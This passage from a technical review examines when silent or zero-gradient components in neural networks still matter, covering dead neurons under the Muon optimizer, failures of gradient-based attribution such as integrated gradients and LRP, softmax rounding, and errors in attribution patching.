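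Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, compared the two criteria in a network that controls three simulated drones providing emergency communications. In one layer, about 45% of neurons were dormant by activation but only 17% were silent by gradient. In another layer, both figures were about 62%. The researchers conclude that a method like ReDo would erase many neurons that are still learning.

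The gap between the dormant and gradient-silent counts depends partly on the thresholds. A neuron counts as dormant if its activation is below 0.5 after normalization within the layer, but as gradient-silent only if its normalized gradient is below 0.08. A neuron that scored 0.3 on both would count as dormant but not gradient-silent. Because the network uses ReLUs, a neuron that was off on every example would have no gradient, so the dormant neurons with large gradients must fire on some inputs.

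Resetting only the neurons that met both criteria raised the average reward by 24.9% compared with the same training method without resets. Here too, dormancy depended on the data, even within a single task. Qiu and colleagues found that 5–18% of neurons in the layers that choose the drones' actions counted as dormant with one drone's observations but not with another's.

*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from combining the two criteria, in agents that adjust the quality of streaming video. Using both left more neurons dormant than resetting by output alone, yet the agents performed better when conditions changed. The number of dormant neurons is therefore a poor measure of how well a network can still learn.

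### How the Muon optimizer can starve a neuron

In language models, Dewulf and colleagues traced dead neurons to the optimizer. They studied Muon, which developers now use to train some of the largest models. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix with one row for each neuron. Let $M$ be a running average of the gradients for this matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The singular value decomposition writes it as

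$$M = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which measure the strength of $M$ along a set of perpendicular directions. Muon drops $\Sigma$ and updates the weights in proportion to $UV^\top$, so that all these directions have equal strength. This doesn't make the updates equal for all neurons.

The leverage of neuron $i$ is $\ell_i = \lVert U_i \rVert^2$, the squared length of its row in $U$. It is also the squared length of the neuron's row in Muon's update, apart from the learning rate. If the matrix is square, every neuron has a leverage of 1 (as long as no singular value is zero). If it is tall, with more neurons than inputs, the leverages add up to $n$ and average $n/m$, but individual neurons can have almost none. Dewulf and colleagues prove that

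$$\ell_i \le \frac{\lVert M_i \rVert^2}{\sigma_n^2},$$

where $M_i$ is the neuron's row in $M$ and $\sigma_n$ is the smallest singular value. A neuron with small gradients therefore gets small updates, unless $\sigma_n$ is small too.

A layer with three neurons and two inputs shows the effect:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.03 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad UV^\top \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.01 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

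The first neuron's gradient was three times as large as the second's, but Muon gives them equal updates. The third neuron's update is still 100 times smaller than theirs. An optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales each weight separately, would largely remove this gap. Under Muon, a neuron that learns slowly also contributes little to the output, which can keep its gradients, and therefore its updates, small.

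In the researchers' own models, leverage under Muon split into two groups, one near the average and one near zero. The neurons near zero collapsed early and did not recover. The researchers then trained models with U-NorMuon, which rescales the rows of Muon's update to equal length only in tall matrices, and the dead neurons disappeared. This is good evidence that unequal updates cause the deaths, because changing the update rule changed the outcome.

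The count of dead neurons in Rnj-1 given earlier comes from the team's check of two open models trained with Muon. Rnj-1 has 8.3 billion parameters. The other, Laguna-XS.2, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, but its first feed-forward layer is an ordinary dense one. The researchers kept the weights fixed and collected gradients for 1,000 steps on each dataset. For Rnj-1, they called a neuron dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average in both of the layer's input matrices and its activation was below 5% of the layer's median. The full counts for both models were:

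| Dataset | Dead in Rnj-1 (of 524,288) | Dead in Laguna-XS.2, first layer (of 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (web text) | 5,633 | 2,341 |
| NemotronCC v2 (web text) | 5,628 | 2,340 |
| Nemotron-CC-Code | 5,626 | 2,340 |
| UltraData-Math | 5,627 | 2,338 |

Dead neurons make up about 1.1% of the neurons in Rnj-1 and 28.6% of those in Laguna's first layer. In each model, more than 99% of the dead neurons were the same on every dataset, so these are not neurons that fire only on code or mathematics, though they could still respond to some kind of text outside the datasets. In Rnj-1, most of the dead neurons were in the early layers, and they made up less than 0.1% of each layer beyond the tenth.

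Dewulf and colleagues call this part of their study preliminary. They could examine only the finished models, so they could not check whether a neuron had received small updates throughout training. A neuron that represents a stable feature might therefore look similar to a dead one. The models' training data is not available, so they used public datasets instead. They set their thresholds based on their own experiments. In Rnj-1's later layers, a fair number of neurons had low leverage but large activations, so low leverage alone is not enough to classify a neuron as dead.

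The location of the dead neurons is also weak evidence that Muon caused them, because OPT, which is older than Muon, had its silent neurons in the early layers too. Laguna's expert subnetworks are a better comparison, because their matrices are wide and Muon should treat their neurons evenly. The researchers found no dead neurons there, as their theory predicts, but these subnetworks all come after the first layer, so depth could be part of the reason.

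### What silent units cost

If dead neurons are wasted capacity, a training method that prevents them should produce a better model. Dewulf and colleagues compared four optimizers at two model sizes, training every model on 100 billion tokens. NorMuon, an earlier method, evens out the rows using a running average. Aurora, their own optimizer, alternates between equalizing the rows and equalizing the singular values, so its updates nearly satisfy both conditions. The table gives average scores on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. For the larger model, it lists MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, separately from the other seven.

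| Optimizer | 340M parameters, all tests | 1.1B parameters, all tests | 1.1B, MMLU | 1.1B, other seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 59.7 |
| NorMuon | 45.7 | 55.1 | 30.1 | 58.7 |
| U-NorMuon | 45.8 | 55.5 | 29.1 | 59.3 |
| Aurora | 46.4 | 57.2 | 38.8 | 59.8 |

Aurora had the highest average at both sizes. But at 1.1 billion parameters, almost all of its lead over Muon comes from MMLU, and the two score nearly the same on the other seven tests. U-NorMuon also prevents dead neurons, yet it scored half a point below Muon. That gap may well be noise, since the scores have no error bars and results on one of the tests range from 60.9 to 70.6 across the four optimizers. Even so, removing the dead neurons was not enough to produce a better model at this size.

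Dewulf and colleagues argue that when U-NorMuon rescales the rows to make them equal, it makes the singular values unequal again. Aurora is meant to avoid this trade-off. If they are right, U-NorMuon's result combines a benefit from live neurons with harm from distorted updates, and we can't separate the two using the test scores.

The loss on held-out text is more favourable to U-NorMuon. In the 340-million-parameter model, it was 2.561, compared with 2.591 for Muon. But in a separate comparison, computing Muon's update exactly instead of using a common approximation lowered the loss by the same amount, from 2.607 to 2.577. Aurora's advantage over Muon grew as the feed-forward layers got wider. Wider layers have taller matrices, so this would be expected if uneven updates waste capacity. But it doesn't isolate the effect of dead neurons, because Aurora also changes the updates of live neurons.

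Zhang and Lin (2026), in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, show mathematically that giving every row an equally large update can slow training. NorMuon can need up to $m$ times as many steps as Muon, where $m$ is the number of rows. In their example, one row of the gradient is $m$ times as large as each of the others. Making the rows equally large turns the update away from the gradient, and with 100 rows the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.2. NorMuon was slower than Muon on artificial problems of this kind but did better in language-model training. Zhang and Lin conclude that equalizing updates doesn't guarantee faster training and that the reason it helps in practice is still unclear.

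Reviving dead neurons directly has also had little effect in a language model. Cetin and colleagues tried reinitializing the incoming weights of dead neurons while training their sparse model, and the average score on their tests rose from 46.2% to 46.6%. They see this as a preliminary sign that reviving neurons could help, but the evidence is weak because the loss stayed almost the same, at 2.298 compared with 2.297.

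These results give some support to the view that silent units are harmless and worth pruning. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues take this view furthest by deliberately pushing units to die. With about 80% of the weights removed, their image classifier was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than one pruned with the best competing method that removes whole neurons. At about 90%, it was still 2.1 points ahead. Units that die under this pressure are therefore a fairly good choice for removal, although the pressure itself seems to reduce accuracy somewhat.

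A network can be sparse without having many dormant units. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared large, fully connected agents with agents of the same kind that had many connections removed. In the fully connected agents, the share of dormant neurons rose late in training and the gradients collapsed. The sparse agents largely avoided both problems and could still learn, which networks with many dormant neurons often can't do.

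Silent units are most clearly harmful when the training targets keep changing, as they do in reinforcement learning. Language models learn from fixed text during pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, so they may have less need for spare neurons then. But a lack of spare neurons could still make it harder for a model to learn something new later, and test scores taken right after pretraining wouldn't show this.

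## Does a zero gradient mean that an input does not matter?

An inactive ReLU unit passes no gradient back, but zero gradients also occur in networks whose units are all active. A gradient measures the effect of very small changes in an input, whereas people who ask whether an input mattered usually mean a large change, such as deleting a word or blacking out part of a photograph. A function can rise steeply and then level off, so the gradient can be zero at a point where a large change in the input would still change the output.

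Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

Suppose a network has a single input $x$, and its output equals $x$ below $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. If 0 represents the absence of the input, then going from 0 to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1. Since $x$ is the only input, it must be responsible for the whole increase. The gradient at $x = 2$ is nevertheless zero, because changing $x$ to 1.9 or 2.1 doesn't change the output. The gradient is correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the input had no effect.

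### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient times input is one of the simplest attribution methods. It scores input $i$ as

$$x_i \,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

where $F$ is the network's output. In a linear model this is the input's weight times its value, which is exactly how much the output would fall if $x_i$ were zero. In any other model it is an estimate based on the slope at a single point. For $f$ at $x = 2$ it gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. An input whose value is zero also scores zero whatever its gradient, so a black pixel never gets any credit.

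Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the points on the line for $f$ are $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

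The score depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the score for $f$ is 0.5. With a baseline of 1.5, the score is 0, because $f$ is already 1 there. That zero is correct too, but it only means that raising the input from 1.5 to 2 does not change $f$.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ makes the score of every black pixel zero, even if the network recognizes an object by its dark outline. A black image is also not always neutral. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) points out that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores when its input is completely black.

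### When integrated gradients returns zero

Software estimates the integral by computing the gradient at a limited number of points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the estimate within 5% of the true value. But suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 in the first 0.5% of the line and then stays constant. If the software uses 100 evenly spaced points starting at 1%, every gradient it computes is zero, so every score is zero even though the output changed by 1.

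Adding up the scores reveals this error, because they should total 1. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the total and the true change in output equals the numerical error of the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the total and add more points if it doesn't match the change in output.

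An input that matters can score zero even when the scores add up to the full change in the output. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Yet setting $x_2$ to 0 would bring the output down to 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and think the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

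The maximum of two inputs causes a similar problem. *IG2* (2024) notes that the smaller input gets a zero gradient along the straight-line path, and obtains a nonzero score for it by changing both the baseline and the path. The original axioms also do not single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms that do identify integrated gradients uniquely within a class of methods.

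### A flat output can have large gradients

The outputs of trained image classifiers level off much as $f$ does. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tracked the logit of the correct class (its raw score before conversion to a probability) along the line from an all-zero baseline to each of 2,500 photographs. On average, the logit completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the line for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19.

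Unlike in the one-input example, the gradients on the plateau were not zero. In Inception-v3, the scores collected after the 90% point were about 2.5 times as large overall as those collected before it. This is possible because the output's slope along the line is a sum over all pixels:

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

If one pixel contributes $+5$ to the output and another contributes $-5$, their contributions cancel, but neither pixel's gradient is zero. A network with such cancellations therefore usually produces a noisy gradient map rather than a blank one.

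When Miglani and colleagues kept only the scores from before the 90% point, the maps were less sensitive to small changes in the image. The maps also ranked the pixels better, as measured by how much the output changed when the researchers removed the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) instead weights each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point, so gradients from the plateau contribute little.

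### Hand-built networks with a known explanation

In a trained network, it is hard to prove that a zero score is wrong because nobody knows exactly what the network computes. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of four small networks by hand. They are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a memory cell $c_t$:

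$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $g_t$ is the new content and $h_t$ is the output. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory the cell keeps, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the result it passes on. All three gates are sigmoid units with values between 0 and 1.

All four networks solve their tasks perfectly. One decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Two others, built differently, decide whether a string contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, where the second letter can come anywhere after the first. The fourth reads brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next.

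Hao applied five attribution methods to them: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (replacing a symbol with zeros) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers. Only gradient times input and integrated gradients on the counting task fully matched the expected explanation. Many of the other maps were partly or completely blank, for several reasons.

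Some of the blank maps were correct. The counting network answers "true" if its score for "true" exceeds its score for "false", but the score for "false" is constant, so every method correctly assigns zero to every symbol when explaining that score. The symbols determine the answer only through the score for "true". A researcher who used the blank map to explain why the network answered "false" might wrongly conclude that it had ignored the string. Attributing the difference between the two scores would show the symbols' effect on the answer.

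The plain gradient also gave a blank map for the score for "true", because of the way the scores were added up. The network receives an a as $(1, 0)$ and a b as $(0, 1)$, and computes

$$g_t = \tanh\big(0.5\,(x_1 - x_2)\big).$$

For an a, the gradient of $g_t$ is about $+0.39$ with respect to $x_1$ and $-0.39$ with respect to $x_2$. Later steps multiply both numbers by the same factor. The letter's score is their sum, which is zero for every letter in every string. Listing the two numbers separately would have shown that the letter mattered. Gradient times input avoids this cancellation because it multiplies one of the two numbers by zero.

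#### Saturated units

In the bracket network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients always gave scores of zero. The brackets clearly matter, since the network predicts the right one every time, and LRP highlighted the matching bracket. The network stores the type of the most recent unclosed bracket as $\tanh(m u)$, where the sign of $u$ depends on the type and $m$ is a large constant, so the stored value is almost exactly 1 or $-1$. If $m$ is 50, as in two of Hao's other networks, and $u$ is 1, the slope of the tanh is about $10^{-43}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\tanh(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 when $z$ is above about 9, so software that computes the slope as $1 - \tanh^2(z)$ gets exactly zero.

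Integrated gradients should handle saturation. Its exact scores could not all be zero here, because the output for the matching bracket differs from the output for the all-zero baseline, so the numerical estimate must have missed the change. With $m = 50$ and room for four open brackets, a bracket scaled by a fraction $\alpha$ produces a pre-activation of $800\alpha$, so the tanh is flat to 32-bit precision after little more than 1% of the line from the baseline to the input.

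The method did better on one of the networks that look for pairs of letters. This network keeps counts in steps of $\tanh(u)$, and Hao increased $u$ to saturate it gradually. At $u = 8$ gradient times input returned a blank map, while integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$. (The blank map at $u = 8$ may contain very small scores. The slope of $\tanh(ux)$ at $x = 1$ is then about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, and Hao displayed other heatmaps as zero when all their values were within $10^{-5}$ of zero.)

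Nonzero scores can still be poor, so Hao tested them by repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring symbol until the string no longer contained any of the pairs. A perfect ranking would require deleting 42.7% of the string on average, and a random one 96.1%. Integrated gradients required 47.5% in the network that counts. In the other network for the same task, which moves through a fixed set of states instead of counting, it required 94.9%, hardly better than chance. In that second network, information about earlier symbols reaches the output through saturated gates, and the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP gave a nonzero score only to the last symbol. The two networks give the same answers, so a researcher could not tell from the answers alone whether to trust the scores.

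#### Blank maps from layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides a unit's score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. Leaving out a small term that prevents division by zero, unit $i$ receives

$$r_i = \sum_j r_j\, \frac{w_{ji}\, a_i}{z_j},$$

where $a_i$ is its activation, $w_{ji}$ its weight to unit $j$, and $z_j$ the pre-activation of unit $j$. A unit with zero activation receives nothing and has nothing to pass back.

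In the counting network, the memory cell goes up for each a and down by the same amount for each b. After an equal number of each, it is back at zero, and LRP gave blank scores to all the letters up to that point. To test whether the exact zero was the cause, Hao made the gates slightly leaky by setting them to $\sigma(m)$, the sigmoid of a constant, and lowering $m$. The test set contained 1,000 random strings, each with at least one balanced beginning of this kind. These are some of the results:

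| $m$ | Gate value | Average memory after a balanced beginning | Accuracy | Strings with blank scores there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | $-0.0087$ | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.993 | $-0.0035$ | 96.1% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 0.999 | $-0.00049$ | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| 9 | 1.000 | $-0.000067$ | 100.0% | 69.9% |
| 12 | 1.000 | $-0.0000033$ | 100.0% | 99.8% |

As the gates saturated, the network became more accurate and its maps became emptier. From $m = 7$ upwards, accuracy stayed at 100% while the share of blank maps rose from 22.0% to 99.8%. The blank maps appeared because the network was counting exactly, so they don't indicate that its output didn't depend on the input.

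These zero scores are partly right, since deleting an entire balanced beginning would leave the final count unchanged. But deleting a single letter from it would change the count by one. The zeros reflect a real cancellation inside the network and don't mean that each letter has no effect.

### Saturated units as switches and memory

Hao saturated the gates on purpose, but trained networks also saturate gates to retain information over many steps. If the forget gate stays at a value $f$ and nothing new is added to the memory, the memory shrinks by a factor of $f$ at every step. With $f = 0.9$, only about 0.003% remains after 100 steps, while with $f = 0.999$ about 90% remains. The slope of a sigmoid with output $f$ is $f(1-f)$, which is about 0.001 in the second case, compared with a maximum of 0.25. A gate that holds information for a long time therefore has to operate where its gradient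 is small. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) concludes from a mathematical analysis that gates that saturate faster also learn long time scales more efficiently.

Such a gate can be important even when its gradient is small. Changing it slightly has little effect, but closing it would erase the memory. Attention weights in language models can also saturate, which causes errors in attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching.

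Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, measured saturation in LSTMs trained to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the Linux source code. They counted a gate as saturated when its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept nearly everything they stored. No forget gate was below 0.1 almost all the time, which would have made its cell use only the current input.

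One memory cell tracked line length, and another stayed on inside quotation marks, once for about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back through only 100. These examples make it plausible that the saturated gates serve as memory, but the gate statistics alone can't prove it. A gate at 0.91 counts as saturated, but a cell whose gate stays at 0.91 retains less than 0.01% of its stored value after 100 steps.

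The first layer was different. Its gates were mostly unsaturated, and Karpathy and colleagues could not explain why.

*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) applies the same cutoffs to a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, that had learned to do arithmetic. Some cells acted as memory much of the time, and a few did so more often in some contexts than in others. Readers have to check how a network defines its gates to interpret such numbers, because an update gate near 1 preserves the old value in this paper but replaces it in the GRU formula that Karpathy and colleagues give.

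### Saturation as a training fault

Saturation can also mean that training has gone wrong. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) trained networks with 1,000 units per layer to recognize triangles, parallelograms and ellipses in small images. In a network with four hidden layers of sigmoid units, the outputs of the last hidden layer quickly fell to nearly 0 and stayed there until about the hundredth epoch of training, while in a network with five hidden layers they never recovered.

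Glorot and Bengio suggest an explanation. At the start of training, the lower layers compute random features that are of little use for the task, so the network predicts better if its output depends mainly on the output layer's biases. Training therefore pushes the last hidden layer's outputs towards 0. A sigmoid is flat where its output is near 0, which blocks the gradients that the lower layers need to improve. A tanh is steepest where its output is 0, so gradients can still pass through it.

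With five hidden layers, the sigmoid network misclassified 82.6% of the test images. A tanh network misclassified 27.2%, and 15.6% with its starting weights rescaled to keep activations and gradients at a similar size from layer to layer. The differences were much smaller on handwritten digits, where the corresponding error rates were 2.21%, 1.76% and 1.64%.

The trapped sigmoid units and the forget gates are saturated, but they affect the rest of the network differently. A forget gate near 1 multiplies a memory that still depends on the text. A hidden unit that stays near 0 passes on nothing about the image, because its output is all that the next layer receives from it.

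### Gradients that round to zero

Sometimes a gradient is zero only because the computer rounded it. A classifier usually converts its logits to probabilities with the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one has a logit 20 higher than the other. Its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20}},$$

and the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, with respect to its logit is $p - 1$, or about $-2 \times 10^{-9}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 1 is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ away, so the sum in the denominator rounds to exactly 1. The probability is then exactly 1, and both the loss and this gradient are exactly 0.

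With two classes, this happens in 32-bit arithmetic once the gap between the logits exceeds about 16.6. The limit is about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and about 7.6 in float16. The gradient for the wrong class is its probability, $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which a 32-bit number can represent. The two gradients should be equal and opposite, but only the correct class's gradient is zero. In float16, the wrong class's gradient also rounds to zero.

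The gradient can vanish when a researcher explains a probability instead of a logit. Miglani and colleagues show that the softmax multiplies the gradient of the target logit by $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the network becomes more certain. A small factor does little harm to a heatmap if the software rescales the colours. But once $p$ has been rounded to 1, the factor is exactly zero and the heatmap is blank. This can also happen with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method based on gradients. Using the logit avoids this factor.

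Rounding can also stop a network from learning. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this rounding error "softmax collapse" in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They studied it in small networks that learned to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). Such networks can memorize the training examples long before they do well on new ones, and this delayed improvement is known as grokking. After memorizing the examples, a network can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, which doesn't change its answers. Eventually the gaps between the logits become so large that the sums in the softmax are rounded off.

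In networks trained without weight decay, performance on new examples stopped improving when the collapse began. Both happened later when the researchers computed the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit, and earlier in 16-bit. When they set the gradient for the correct class to zero by hand, the improvement stopped in a very similar way, which supports their view that the missing gradients were the cause.

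Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1 - x} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

For logits of 10 and $-10$, this gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.8% instead of $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which is large enough not to be lost in the sum. With this change, networks that had been stuck at chance on new examples learned to solve the task, still without weight decay. The zero gradients were an artifact of the arithmetic, but they did keep the network from improving for as long as training used them.

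## If changing a component has no measured effect, is it unused?

Researchers can test a component without a gradient by replacing the activation of a neuron or an attention head and running the network again. If the output stays the same, the network may still use the component, because other parts could be compensating for the change. To save time, researchers often estimate the effect instead of measuring it, and the estimate can be close to zero when the real effect is large.

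### Activation patching and its fast estimate

Activation patching needs two prompts. On the clean prompt, the model does what the researcher wants to explain, such as completing "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". The other prompt supplies the replacement activations, and might name Beijing instead of Barcelona. Let $L$ be a number calculated from the model's output, such as the log probability of "Spain", and let $n(x)$ be the activation of component $n$ on prompt $x$. The effect of patching the component is

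$$I(n) = L\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{other}})\big) - L(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where the arrow means that the researcher overwrites the activation and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

Every component needs its own run, and there can be a great many. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion possible patches for the neurons of a 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens, since each neuron has a separate activation at each token. Attribution patching avoids these runs by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient:

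$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{other}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\right|_{x_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation give an estimate of the effect of patching each component. Researchers can then actually patch the highest-ranked components, which reveals any whose effects were overestimated. A component with a mistakenly low estimate is never checked this way, so false negatives are a more serious problem than false positives.

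### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Saturated attention weights are one source of false negatives. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, which gives each of those tokens a score. A softmax then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on the first is the sigmoid of $d$, the first token's score minus the second's.

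Suppose that patching the query lowers the gap from 10 to $-2$. The weight on the first token changes by

$$\sigma(-2) - \sigma(10) = 0.1192 - 0.99995 \approx -0.88,$$

so the head now attends mostly to the other token. But the slope of the sigmoid at $d = 10$ is only about 0.000045, and the linear estimate of the change is

$$-12 \times 0.000045 \approx -0.0005,$$

which is some 1,600 times too small.

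Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the two-token case, this gives the correct drop of 0.88. Doing this calculation for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

They also found false negatives caused by cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is $-0.95$, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by about 5%, giving $-1.00$, the estimated total is zero.

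The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect passes through a single layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the original estimate of 0 unchanged. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by 11, which gives 0.09. This is larger than the true effect, but it may move the component far enough up the ranking for a researcher to measure its effect by actually patching it.

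Kramár and colleagues tested both repairs on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, with the Barcelona prompt, many of the attention components that the basic method missed were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. Calculating the weights exactly corrected most of the misses. GradDrop made the biggest difference for three neurons that the basic method had badly missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, as expected if cancellation caused the misses. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

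Even without repairs, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other fast methods in the comparison. With both repairs, it still ranked a small minority of components too low. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

To check what the repaired method could still miss, they patched random subsets of components. For each component outside the top 1,024, they compared the average effect of subsets that included it with the average effect of subsets that didn't. A statistical test then gave an upper limit on the largest missed effect, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. The limit assumes that the effects of different components are roughly additive.

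### Errors from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, locate most of the error further downstream. If patching changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, the output changes by

$$L(a+\delta) - L(a) = \nabla L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second measures how much the response curves, and it depends on everything between the component and the output.

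For neurons, Zhang and Wang compared this curvature with that of the neuron's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole path was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

They therefore add the second term for the whole path, which software can calculate without working out all of $H$. A multi-step version divides $\delta$ into equal steps and applies the correction at each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the name task, the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

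| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

The correction works very well in some cases, but on factual questions most of the error remains. In Pythia-410M, a single correction step made the estimates worse because the patches were too large for the approximation. Such errors can produce false negatives. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

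The correction takes extra work for each component, so Zhang and Wang use the size of the second term relative to the first as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang criticize Kramár and colleagues' repairs as local fixes that are bound to be incomplete, but left them out of their own comparison because the repairs apply to different kinds of component. The criticism is not entirely fair, because calculating the attention weights exactly doesn't rely on local curvature, and GradDrop deals specifically with paths through later layers. For a query, the softmax is also part of the downstream response, so the two accounts agree about much of the mechanism. They disagree about which part of the network usually causes the error, and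 this may depend on whether researchers patch queries and keys or whole heads and neurons.

The two-token case also shows that the methods are not interchangeable. The one-step correction changes the estimate from $-0.0005$ to $-0.0038$, still about 230 times too small, while five steps give $-1.01$, about 15% too large. The warning score is 6, far above the threshold, so a researcher would at least know not to trust the estimate.

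### Two units joined by a maximum

Now suppose that a researcher patches a component for real and the effect is exactly zero. Take a network that copies its input $x$ into two identical units, $a$ and $b$, and outputs the larger:

$$y = \max(a, b), \qquad a = b = x.$$

For $x = 1$ the output is 1. Setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero leaves it at $\max(0, 1) = 1$, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The two units together produce the entire output, even though removing either one alone has no effect.

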